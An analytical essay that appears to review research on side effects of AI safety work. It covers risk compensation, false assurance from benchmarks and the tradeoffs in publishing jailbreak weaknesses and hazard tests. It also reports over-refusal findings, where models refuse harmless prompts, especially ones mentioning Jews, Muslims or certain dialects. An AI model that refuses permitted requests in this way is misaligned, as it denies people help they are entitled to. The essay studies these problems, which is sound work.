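| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

Without a ceiling, more safety work never makes the world safer, because the company adds enough capability to more than cancel the safety gain. With a ceiling, safety work first does harm and later helps, as it did with aeroplanes. These percentages illustrate the logic and aren't forecasts. The essay leaves open how large the effect is for AI, and says that in most fields people probably offset only part of a safety improvement.

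A commenter objected that the argument applies only if companies are holding back because of safety, since a safeguard can't speed up companies that are already going as fast as they can. The essay's author largely accepted this for the systems of the time, but expected companies to hold back more as AI became more valuable and more dangerous.

#### Several companies or countries in a race

Competition can make the problem worse. Robert Trager and four co-authors modeled how companies trade safety against performance, and Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains the model. Suppose researchers discover a cheap way to align most AI systems and tell every company about it. Each company could then offer the same performance at less risk, or accept the old level of risk and offer better performance, which would help it beat its rivals. If every company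 chooses better performance, competition can wipe out the whole safety gain.

The model implies that safety research may help most when companies are reckless. A company that already pushes performance as far as is practical can't go much further, so it keeps the whole benefit of a safety improvement. A fairly careful company has room to take more risk, and a small improvement may encourage it to do so. In some versions of the model, total risk ends up higher than it would have been without the improvement. However, Modeling Cooperation notes that this result requires restrictive assumptions and is "highly unlikely to apply in practice".

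Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found something similar for two countries racing to deploy a technology that endangers both. As long as neither is using the riskiest versions, risk compensation will reduce or reverse the benefit of making those versions safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms race forever if the risk of disaster is low and don't race at all if it is high. If that is right, safety work that lowers the risk could start a race that fear had prevented.

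These results come from equations, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence about how people behave. Pairs of players chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often. A safeguard may therefore do little to restrain a company that believes it is losing. But the volunteers didn't face lawsuits or a real disaster, so a company's managers might be more cautious.

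### False assurance

In the simple model above, the company knows how dangerous its system is. Suppose instead that it believes outsiders have done twice as much safety work as they really have. With *S* = 2 and *k* = 1, it deploys 3 units of capability instead of 1. It believes the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 47%, but the real chance is 22%. If it had known the truth, the chance would have been 61%. The amount of safety work is the same in both cases, so the extra danger comes entirely from the company's mistake.

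Safety test results can lead people to trust a model more than the evidence supports. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety benchmark that incorporates new government rules on AI, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores. Those scores came entirely from the companies' filters, which blocked the test prompts before they reached the models. The filters worked well, but the test didn't show how the models themselves would respond. Someone who took the scores as evidence about the models might give the models more freedom where the filters were weaker or absent.

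The same benchmark shows that a safeguard can work less well in some languages than in others. Scores fell by 0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 0.08 for Llama 3 8B, where a perfect score is 1. A bank that tested a chatbot only in English could easily overestimate how safe it was for customers who use other languages.

Safetywashing, or presenting capability gains as safety progress, also gives false assurance. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting results on a version of a bias test where scores have a correlation of about 77% with capability. The test includes that version as a contrast to its real bias questions. A reader who saw the score rise might conclude that the model had become less prejudiced, when it might only have become better at answering questions.

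False assurance is the easiest of these harms for a researcher to reduce, because it depends on what people believe. The researcher can add one paragraph to a paper listing the attacks a safeguard doesn't stop and the languages in which nobody has tested it.

### Tests that stop a release

Some safety research slows deployment. Song and colleagues point out that companies and regulators base important deployment decisions on risk assessments, and researchers supply the tests for those assessments. For example, a company might shelve a model it planned to release next month because internal tests show that the model sometimes does things its users haven't authorised.

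In such a case, safety work would slow deployment. But the company would also be holding back for safety, and that is when risk compensation matters. If a research team then found a way to keep the model within its limits, the company could release it. Compared with no deployment, every other risk the model poses would count as added harm, even though the team's method made the model safer.

A test and a safeguard can therefore have opposite effects on deployment, even if the same team develops both. Tests may also limit risk compensation. One commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* argued that much technical safety work helps people agree on how dangerous AI is, which makes it less likely that one company will underestimate the danger and press ahead while the others wait.

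### Have better safeguards widened deployment?

One stated aim of safety research is wider use of AI. According to Song and colleagues, a trusted ecosystem helps people "embrace AI with confidence" and leaves the most room for innovation. If the research succeeds, people will use AI more than they otherwise would.

Two economic models explain why companies might respond in this way. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses lose money when the AI they use causes safety problems, so the provider can charge them more for a safer model. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) looks at firms that give AI more authority than their security can handle. If a breach would be very expensive, a more capable model can lead such a firm to use AI less. Better safeguards should then lead it to use AI more.

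Neither model measures how much safeguards have increased deployment. The first also partly supports the reply that AI would have become useful by other routes, because companies that can sell safety have a reason to pay for it themselves.

Figures for total use can't show how much a safeguard increases use, because use also grows when models become cheaper or more capable. A company could get better evidence by introducing the safeguard for randomly chosen business customers several months before the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that use grows by 60% among customers with the safeguard and by 45% among those without it. The safeguard has then increased use by about 10%, since 1.60 / 1.45 is about 1.10. If it also halves the risk per use, total risk is about 55% of what it would have been without the safeguard. Total risk would rise only if the safeguard more than doubled use.

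The company would also need to record what customers allow the system to do. A firm might run the same number of tasks as before but let the AI make payments without asking anyone, and this bolder use wouldn't show up in a count of tasks. The experiment would also have to last long enough for people to adjust to a safer product, which often takes months or years.

Such an experiment couldn't detect the largest effect, which is on whether a company releases a model at all. To measure that, researchers would need companies' internal records of which models they held back, which safeguard changed their minds and how long they would otherwise have waited.

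### Developing protective technology first

If safety work can speed up dangerous technology, researchers need some way to choose between projects. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a principle he called differential technological development, under which people should try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. For AI, this means, for example, having a reliable way to detect AI-designed cyberattacks before models become good at designing them.

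Under this principle, a project's value depends on how much it advances protection relative to danger. Suppose one method halves a model's harmful answers and raises its score on a programming test from 60 to 70, while another cuts harmful answers by only 40% and leaves the programming score at 60. The first method is better on safety alone, but the principle may favour the second, because better programming also helps people who write malware and engineers who build the next model. Researchers who follow the principle therefore have to measure both effects on the same model and report them together. Ren and colleagues similarly want researchers who publish a new safety test to report its correlation with capability.

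They also advise researchers to focus on problems that won't go away as models get larger. If larger models will stop repeating common misconceptions anyway, a project on misconceptions solves that problem a little sooner at best, while one on jailbreaks may still matter in ten years.

*Notes on risk compensation* partly conflicts with this. To avoid encouraging bolder deployment, it recommends improving the safety of systems that companies would deploy anyway, rather than more powerful ones that they are holding back out of fear. However, the lasting problems are likely to be in those more powerful systems. The essay acknowledges this difficulty, and adds that work on future systems is less likely to duplicate what companies are already doing.

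One way to avoid this problem is to combine research on powerful systems with a rule that limits the capability of the systems companies may deploy. The rule would work like the ceiling in the table above. When capability is limited to 3, raising safety work from 4 to 10 increases the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 47% to 74%, whereas without a limit the same research reduces it to 41%.

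## Does publishing weaknesses and hazard tests help attackers more than defenders

Successful safety work leads to wider deployment as a side effect. Some safety papers carry a more direct risk because their main result is a weakness in a safeguard or a measure of how much a model knows about weapons. Anyone can read them, including people who want to use the weakness or the knowledge.

### Why researchers publish dangerous findings

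A company can't fix a weakness it doesn't know about, and outsiders can't check the fix unless they know what it was meant to stop. Similarly, before a developer can remove information about nerve agents from a model, someone has to test how much of it the model contains, and that requires questions about nerve agents.

Song and colleagues think that even rivals may gain from sharing some of these findings. For instance, a company that discovers a global risk of criminal misuse in a new system may want others to know so that they can help reduce it. But it could be sensitive to share methods for drawing *more* dangerous capabilities out of a system, as opposed to methods for testing for them.

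*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological hazards, argues for detailed reports because they let other scientists check a company's results and give society time to prepare defences. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that detailed test transcripts might reveal hazardous information. It suggests blacking out sensitive passages that aren't central to the results, or restricting who can read the riskiest reports. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?* (2025) puts detailed test methods in a "gray area" even for exchanges between governments' AI safety institutes. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how much detail to publish and who may see the rest.

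### When publication favours defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that decide whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more.

Attackers gain nothing from a paper if they already had the knowledge or would soon have found it themselves. They also gain little if they lack the skill or equipment to use it. The paper helps those who can apply the finding but could not have made it. An intelligence agency may have found a chatbot's weakness already, and a teenager may not be able to follow the paper. A competent gang of fraudsters could be unable to find the weakness but able to exploit it after reading about it.

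How a finding is published affects how many people can apply it. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *The WMDP Benchmark* that finding a weakness in a valuable computer system can take years, but much less skilled people can use it once someone has packaged the attack as a tool. A paper that includes ready-to-run code therefore helps more attackers than one that only describes the weakness in general terms.

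Defenders gain from publication only if a fix exists and they can distribute it widely. Software often meets both conditions, since a company can send an update to a million computers in a few days. A flaw in a common lock is harder to fix because somebody has to replace the lock on every door. A vaccine against a new pathogen can take years to develop, and publishing more bomb physics would do little to protect a city from a nuclear weapon.

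Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers have borrowed their views on openness from computer security, where publication often helps defenders more than attackers, and that the same can't be assumed for AI. They reach this conclusion tentatively, by comparing fields rather than counting attacks. They wrote before ChatGPT existed, but their questions still apply.

### The same weakness in two models

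Suppose researchers find a kind of request that gets harmful answers from two models. One is hosted, meaning its owner runs it and users can only send it messages. Anyone can download the other model's weights.

| Question | Hosted model | Model with public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have found it anyway? | Perhaps, but the owner can watch for suspicious attempts | More likely, since they can experiment in private |
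| Can defenders act on it? | Yes, by retraining the model or adding a filter | Mostly in later models |
| How fast does a fix spread? | To every user at once | It may never reach existing copies |

An example with invented numbers shows how much the last two rows matter. Suppose a few attackers already know the weakness and use it successfully 10 times a week, and that publishing it would raise this to 150 times a week. The owner of the hosted model won't notice the weakness unless told, but can fix it two weeks after hearing of it. Nobody can fix the downloaded copies. The table counts successful uses over 40 weeks.

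| What the researchers do | Hosted, complete fix | Hosted, fix stops 90% | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep quiet | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Publish at once | 300 | 870 | 6,000 |
| Tell the owner, publish after two weeks | 20 | 590 | 5,720 |
| Tell the owner, never publish | 20 | 58 | 400 |

If the fix is complete, even immediate publication is better than silence, and warning the owner privately first is far better. If the fix stops 90% of attempts, publication does more harm than silence, because 15 times as many people try the attack afterward. Warning the owner and then publishing is better than silence only if the fix stops more than about 93% of attempts.

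This is a practical problem because AI companies doubt they can fix some weaknesses. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) quotes Google's explanation that fully preventing jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible". OpenAI excludes some reports because the problem "cannot be fixed directly".

The bottom row looks best in every column, but the table leaves out most reasons for publishing. Other companies may have the same weakness and need to hear about it, and an owner who never expects publicity may never fix it. For the public model, immediate publication would be justified only if it prevented more than 5,600 successful uses of later models.

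That last figure is probably too pessimistic. People who hold a model's weights can often override its safety training with further training, so many attackers don't need the paper. If publication raised successful uses of the public model only from 10 a week to 12, it would add 80 over the 40 weeks instead of 5,600. So a paper on a weakness that can't be repaired may do little harm, but only because the model was already easy to misuse.

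### What computer security settled on

Computer security researchers had this argument decades ago. Some reported flaws privately to companies, which ignored them. Others published all the details immediately, which got the companies' attention but left users exposed until the companies fixed the flaws.

The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells the owner privately, allows time to prepare a fix, and then publishes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between finders and companies, normally allows 45.

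The prospect of publication puts pressure on the owner of a flawed system to fix it. In a 2010 study of software companies, Ashish Arora and colleagues found that disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

Much of this applies to a hosted model, because its owner can receive a private report and change the model for everyone. The main difference is that a software flaw is often a specific mistake in the code, so the finder can tell when it is gone. A model that has stopped responding to one harmful request may still respond to a reworded one, so nobody can be confident on day 90 that the repair is finished. If the model's weights are public, the waiting period mainly helps developers building the next model.

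Coordinated disclosure also requires the system's owner to accept reports. Piao and colleagues studied the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting weaknesses. Only 18% mentioned AI weaknesses in their policies. Among companies that provide foundation models, 8% had no such channel.

Companies were also selective about what they wanted to hear. Of the policies that mentioned each problem, these counted it as a valid report:

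| Problem | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a model by querying it | 9 | 1 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Fabricated information | 1 | 6 |

Piao and colleagues suggest that companies readily accept reports about model copying because it threatens their own property. Google says it excludes jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session. That reasoning fits a programme meant to protect customers' accounts, but it leaves out anyone the user goes on to harm. Five of the companies most open to AI reports run a separate channel for them, so someone may still read a report that the main programme excludes.

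NeurIPS requires authors to follow the system owner's disclosure procedures, but this gives them little guidance if the owner has no procedures or if those procedures exclude jailbreaks. The conference also asks authors to provide enough information to reproduce their results, possibly including the code. An author who has found a serious weakness has to decide alone how to reconcile the two requirements.

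### Getting a report to every affected company

The same weakness often affects several companies' models. In the invented example, the researchers warn one company two weeks before publishing, but the other affected companies get no advance notice.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. It found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. A researcher who wants to warn every company has to fill in each one's form. One form has 53 fields and another has 7, and only three of the systems allow anonymous reports. The paper concludes that flaw reporting for AI is "decades behind" its software equivalent.

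Shayne Longpre and other co-authors had already described the problem in 2025 and proposed a broad definition of a flaw. The 2026 paper follows them by defining a flaw as anything that lets an AI system violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. That probably includes over-refusal as well as jailbreaks. The new reporting system puts each report into a standard format and sends it to the developers, security agencies and incident databases the reporter chooses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop it. Nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

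The paper's impact statement illustrates the on-balance reading. In it, Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would be a target for attackers, and that people could abuse the system for distributing reports. To reduce the first risk, the system doesn't store reports centrally. They judge that the benefits outweigh the risks if the right safeguards are in place.

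### What biology settled on

Biologists faced a harder version of the problem, because human bodies can't be patched like software. In 2011 two laboratories, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, produced forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters of publication said the results would help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Opponents feared that someone would copy the work.

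The US government's biosecurity advisory board first recommended that the journals leave out the methods. In March 2012, after seeing revised manuscripts, it reversed its recommendation, and both papers were published with their methods by June. No workable system had existed for giving the details only to people who needed them. That March, the US government also told its agencies to review the research they fund on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins if it involves any of seven kinds of experiment. Later rules gave universities and laboratories duties too.

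The most useful lesson for AI is to review risky research while it is being planned. By the time the board saw the H5N1 papers, the work was finished and many people had heard about it. Reviewers at the planning stage could have asked whether a less dangerous experiment would answer the same question.

A list of 15 biological agents would be much harder to imitate in AI research, because a language model's weakness may concern any subject and a researcher can find it on a laptop, without a government grant or a secure laboratory. But AI researchers have an easier way to share dangerous material selectively, with no close equivalent in virology. They can keep a set of test questions on their own computers, run other people's models on them and report only the scores.

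*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a review procedure for hazardous findings in AI. The lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and at least one outside expert would decide what to withhold. They would sign a public log that records what kinds of material they withheld and when they will reconsider, and others could challenge the decision. This would make it harder for a company to call an embarrassing result too dangerous to publish. Attackers could also learn from the log that there is something worth looking for, but they would learn little else if the entry were vague enough.

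### How one hazard test was released

Li and colleagues published the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that cost more than $200,000 to develop. They did so because the existing tests were private, which kept most researchers from working on ways to remove dangerous knowledge from models.

The questions are meant to cover knowledge that comes before the most dangerous facts, is closely related to them or forms one part of them, without asking about those facts directly. A model that can't answer the questions probably can't help with a weapon, but correct answers don't prove that it can.

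Subject experts then flagged questions they considered sensitive, and the team removed those immediately. Two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers helped check the set against US export controls.

The team withheld 122 sensitive biology questions and used them as a private test. Two models scored similarly on the private and public questions, both before and after training to remove their hazardous knowledge. Two models are a small sample, but the result suggests that the public questions can substitute for the private ones. If so, other researchers lost very little by not having the private questions.

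The release also illustrates the difference between hosted and public models. On the biology questions, where guessing gives 25%, the removal method cut one model's score from 65.5% to 29.3%. But in a separate test on computer security, further training restored the lost knowledge, so the method doesn't protect a model whose weights are public. The method also removed harmless knowledge. The same model's score on an ordinary virology exam fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, which would be a loss to a student.

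Defenders have used the test. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on another way to stop models from disclosing dangerous knowledge, uses a version with 3,668 questions. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer reports its new model's results on the 408 chemistry questions and rightly cautions that a higher score means more knowledge, not stronger safeguards. An attacker could also use public scores to find out which downloadable model knows the most. That is a real harm, but a small one if the attacker could learn much the same by trying the models.

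### Whether attackers use published work

Direct evidence is scarce. In *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that some hostile users had tried publicly available jailbreak prompts on Gemini without success. This shows that attackers use published material and that a model's owner can be ready for it. But the report doesn't trace the prompts to academic papers, and it would not include attackers who succeeded unnoticed.

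Piao and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. They compared 320 AI incidents recorded up to December 2024 with 260 academic articles, and found that most of the incidents concerned harmful content, whereas the articles concentrated on technical weaknesses. If attackers relied heavily on research papers, one would expect a closer match. The comparison can't rule out such reliance, however, because the incidents come from a public database that depends on people noticing and reporting them, and the theft of a model by quiet copying is unlikely to appear there.

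The owners of hosted models could learn much more by counting, in their own logs, how often people tried a particular weakness in the weeks before a paper described it, in the weeks after, and once a fix was in place. If attempts rose from 40 a week to 600 after publication, while attempts at a similar unpublished weakness stayed level, the paper would be the likely cause. If attempts had already reached 500 before publication, attackers evidently hadn't needed the paper. Owners would also have to separate harmful uses from those of researchers and curious readers, who may account for most of the increase.

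Nobody has logs for a model that people run on their own computers, so investigators would have to search criminal forums, seized devices and court records for code or wording that first appeared in a paper. These sources could show that attackers had used a paper, but they would miss careful attackers, so a lack of evidence would not prove that nobody had used it.

Investigators need to know when a weakness became public to make any of these comparisons. Longpre and colleagues examined 12 reporting systems, and only CERT's and Google's include a question about whether the person reporting a weakness has published it or is about to.

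## Who bears the errors of safeguards

A published weakness can help attackers, but the harms of a safeguard fall mostly on people with no bad intentions. A safeguard can err by letting harmful text through or by blocking harmless text. It adds only the second kind of error, because the harmful text would have got through without it. Unlike political censorship, these wrong blocks are accidents, and developers would like to eliminate them.

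Wrong blocks can be far more common than a filter's accuracy suggests. In an invented example, a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It then blocks 95 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 blocked requests are harmful. Catching every harmful request would stop only five more, while lowering the rate of wrong blocks to 0.1% would spare about 9,000 harmless requests.

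The 1% is also an average. Suppose a tenth of the harmless requests come from speakers of one dialect, and the filter wrongly blocks 3% of those requests, or about 3,000. The other 7,000 wrong blocks are spread over everyone else, at a rate of 0.8%. Speakers of the dialect make a tenth of the requests but bear three tenths of the errors, and a paper that reported only the average would not show this difference.

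### Detoxification and text by minorities

Some of the earliest evidence about language models comes from detoxification, which makes a model less likely to produce slurs, threats and other abuse. In 2021 two teams tested it for side effects. Both mainly measured how well a model predicted real text, since a model that predicts a group's writing badly will probably also understand and continue it badly.

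Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained one model on ordinary web text and others on versions filtered with Perspective, a widely used program that scores text for toxicity. The strictest filter removed 78% of the documents. With that filter, the share of harmless prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 44% to 17%, again by Perspective's scores.

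A higher loss means that a model predicts text less well. Before filtering, the loss was almost the same on text about female actors (3.414) and male actors (3.412). Filtering raised both losses, but it raised the loss on text about female actors more, which created a gap. It also widened an existing gap between tweets in African-American English, where the unfiltered model's loss was 5.53, and tweets in English typical of white Americans, where it was 4.77.

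In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu, Pathak and colleagues applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, and by 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". As they increased the strength of another method, perplexity on African-American English rose from about three times that on white-aligned English to almost 400 times.

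Crowdworkers who compared continuations of 100 half-finished tweets also found that the detoxified models did worse on tweets in African-American English. All the detoxified models tended to change the subject.

The cause was the human-labelled examples from which these methods learn what is toxic. Raters who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse. Abusive comments also target minorities unusually often, so a word like "gay" is overrepresented in them. A program trained on these labels treats the dialect and the word as signs of toxicity, and the detoxified model learns to avoid both. Welbl and colleagues examined the texts from their most strictly filtered model that Perspective still rated as probably toxic, and found that 30% contained the word "gay".

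Detoxification did some good for speakers of African-American English as well. Human raters scored the toxicity of tweet continuations from 0 to 1, and the average fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for that dialect and from 0.10 to 0.04 for white-aligned English. The sample of 100 texts for each model and dialect is too small to tell which group gained more, but there is no sign in these results that the filter protected only white users.

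A large gap in loss is evidence of bias, but a filter can be biased and still leave only a small gap. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter on finished output accepts at least a share ε of what the model writes, it can raise the loss per token (a word or piece of a word) by at most −ln(ε)/*n* on a text of *n* tokens. For a filter that accepts at least 1% and a text of 100 tokens, the maximum increase is 0.046. A filter could therefore reject nearly everything about female actors and barely change the loss per token.

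### Robustness and unequal accuracy

Robustness training can distribute errors unequally even if every label is right. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) used a standard set of pictures with ten equally common classes to train some image classifiers normally and others adversarially, on pictures altered to fool them.

| Class | Error on normal pictures, ordinary training | Error on normal pictures, adversarial training | Error under attack, adversarial training |
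|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

With ordinary training, every class had a 100% error rate under attack, so adversarial training made all of them more robust. But cats gained least and paid most. On normal pictures, the gap between cats and cars grew from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points. (As a ratio it shrank slightly, from 6.3 to 5.7. Percentage points are the better measure of harm here, because they show how many more pictures the classifier gets wrong.)

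Xu and colleagues explain this with a model of two classes, one more varied than the other. Suppose a program sorts pictures by a single score. Cars score −3 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and cats score +3 with a standard deviation of 2. The cut-off with the fewest errors is about −0.78, which misclassifies 1.3% of cars and 3.0% of cats. Now suppose an attacker can shift any score by 1 towards the other class. The averages are then effectively −2 and +2, and the best cut-off moves to −0.34. On normal pictures, this new cut-off misclassifies only 0.4% of cars but 4.7% of cats. Cats, the more varied class, do worse because the attack leaves less room between the classes, and moving the cut-off towards the cats then prevents more errors on cars than it adds on cats.

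The paper warns that a robust face recognition system could protect some ethnic groups less than others, which would wrong people in a way that mistaking a cat for a dog does not. Refusal training could have a similar effect, though this is an analogy and not a finding about language models. Harmless questions about drug doses resemble harmful requests more than questions about cake do, so a model trained to resist disguised requests might wrongly refuse the drug questions first.

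Researchers have tried to make robust image classifiers fairer. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) reported a significant improvement, but *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) still called the fairness of such models "not satisfying".

### Over-refusal in current models

Two tests have become standard for measuring over-refusal. XSTest pairs safe prompts with similar unsafe ones, and OR-Bench collects harmless prompts that look like dangerous requests.

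Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, ran both tests and two others on 21 models with public weights, using other language models to judge the answers. On OR-Bench, over-refusal ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%. These are some of the results:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts given an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
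| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the rates of over-refusal and unsafe answers were practically uncorrelated (−0.03). Making a given filter stricter will usually reduce unsafe answers and increase over-refusal, but a better model can have less of both. The need for safety therefore doesn't by itself justify a high rate of over-refusal. The unsafe-answer rates are less certain than the refusal rates because the two judge models often rated the same answer differently for safety.

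These were no longer leading models in 2026, and newer models do much better on the older tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets and found the classic over-refusal tests close to saturated. However, it recorded the model's own refusals separately from prompts that a company's filter blocked, so a low refusal rate doesn't mean that users always got an answer.

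Models still refuse many harmless requests on harder tests. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) selects prompts in several languages that lie close to the point where a model switches from answering to refusing, and these prompts raised over-refusal in every model and language tested. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test for models that take spoken input, Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of harmless queries and MiMo-V2-Omni 45.4%. Refusals fell when the models also received a written description of the background. Researchers choose the prompts in these tests to be difficult, so the rates don't estimate how often models refuse in ordinary use. A model that refuses half the prompts in such a test might refuse only one in 10,000 ordinary requests.

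### Differences by topic, identity and language

Refusals also depend on whom a prompt mentions. According to Hasan and Biswas, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos. Its predecessor refused to respond to someone who said they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that the reply might seem discriminatory. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that GPT-4o, Llama-70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused most often when the prompt mentioned Jews or Muslims. Developers presumably wanted to protect these groups, but the refusals may make it harder for members to discuss their own lives.

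In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked models to complete sentences from Wikipedia and varied what users said about themselves. Gemma-3-12B failed to complete the sentence 7.5 percentage points more often when the user wrote "I'm Black" than when the user wrote "I'm White". The difference almost vanished when the instruction was in African-American English and didn't state the user's race. Haq and Saldías attribute the failures to safety training that makes models react to words that explicitly state identity.

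This explanation is doubtful. Of 1,743 failures, only 38 were outright policy refusals. The others were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, which is reasonable when the prompt is half a sentence. Each condition also used only one wording of the instruction. The experiment did find unequal service, but the model's failure to understand the prompts could explain much of it. The other model tested, Qwen-3-VL-8B, had no refusals.

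When safeguards differ between languages, the more serious error is often missing protection. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models refused fewer harmful requests in languages with little training data, while still answering harmless ones. Speakers of the best-served language can get more needless refusals than others. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili, while Gemini refused none in either.

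Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, measured both errors for five open systems in eleven languages. Two of them work for an online-safety company. The harmless texts deliberately resembled hateful ones, such as replies that quote hate speech to condemn it. The hateful texts contained no slurs or swearing. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of harmless texts flagged and the second is the share of hateful texts missed.

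| System | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of offensive words | 53% / 61% | 4% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41% / 15% | 43% / 50% | 23% / 72% |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26% / 9% | 29% / 63% | 20% / 77% |
| PolyGuard | 61% / 1% | 69% / 16% | 57% / 40% |

The systems flag less harmless text from Hindi speakers partly because they recognise less Hindi text of any kind, so the first figures alone don't show that Hindi speakers get the best service. The last three systems were built to screen requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech, so they might do better at screening those requests.

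### Reducing both errors

A larger model can reduce both kinds of error at once. In nine of the eleven languages, the larger Qwen3Guard flagged fewer harmless texts and missed less hate than the small version. In Arabic and Hindi, which were already the worst served, it flagged fewer harmless texts but missed more hate, so these languages fell further behind the others.

Better training data can help more directly. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, studied filters for programs that generate images from text. A filter trained only on standard American English had an average accuracy of 95%, but only 68% for the worst-served group. When they divided the same amount of training data equally between standard English and five dialects, the worst group's accuracy rose to almost 100%. Even a training set with 1% dialect text nearly closed the gap. However, the dialect text was machine-translated,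 and real speakers may vary more.

Developers can also change what they reward in training. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) trains a model on harmless prompts and scores each answer by averaging judgements of how helpful it is and whether it is a refusal. The model can't get the highest score by refusing every prompt that looks suspicious.

### Did the safeguard widen the gap?

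Authors can correctly argue that a safeguard that works worse for some groups adds no new kind of harm. All deployed models serve some groups worse than others, including those used for speech recognition, translation and search, and Weidinger and colleagues had this problem on their 2021 list. Whether the safeguard adds more of this harm depends on whether the same model had the same gap between groups before the safeguard was added.

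Kim and colleagues come closest to a clean test. An open filter called NSFW-T wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard English, 32.4% in African-American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. When the team ran the image generator without safeguards, a prompt's dialect hardly affected how harmful the images were, so worse images don't explain the extra flags. Random typing errors that altered prompts by a similar amount didn't produce the extra flags, so the filter was evidently reacting to the dialect.

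Several of the studies above also allow a comparison. The last row comes from *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), in which Llama-3.1-8B judged pairs of tweets before and after training meant to make it treat dialects equally.

| What the gap measures | Without the safeguard | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on text about female and male actors | 0.002 | Larger |
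| Perplexity on African-American and white-aligned English | About 3 times | Up to almost 400 times |
| Error on pictures of cats and cars | 9.5 points | 28.7 points |
| Harmless prompts flagged in Chicano and standard English | None | 28.2 points |
| Refusals for African-American and standard English | None | 2.6 points |

The reply fails in all five cases, because each safeguard created or widened a gap, but it doesn't fail everywhere. NSFW-T flagged fewer harmless prompts in Jamaican English than in standard English, and OpenAI's moderation filter flagged almost none in any dialect. Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the image while the program is generating it, also affected harmless prompts nearly equally across dialects. But it removed much less toxic content. With toxic prompts in African-American English, 87.5% of the images that one detector had flagged remained toxic, compared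 with 3.3% under a stricter safeguard.

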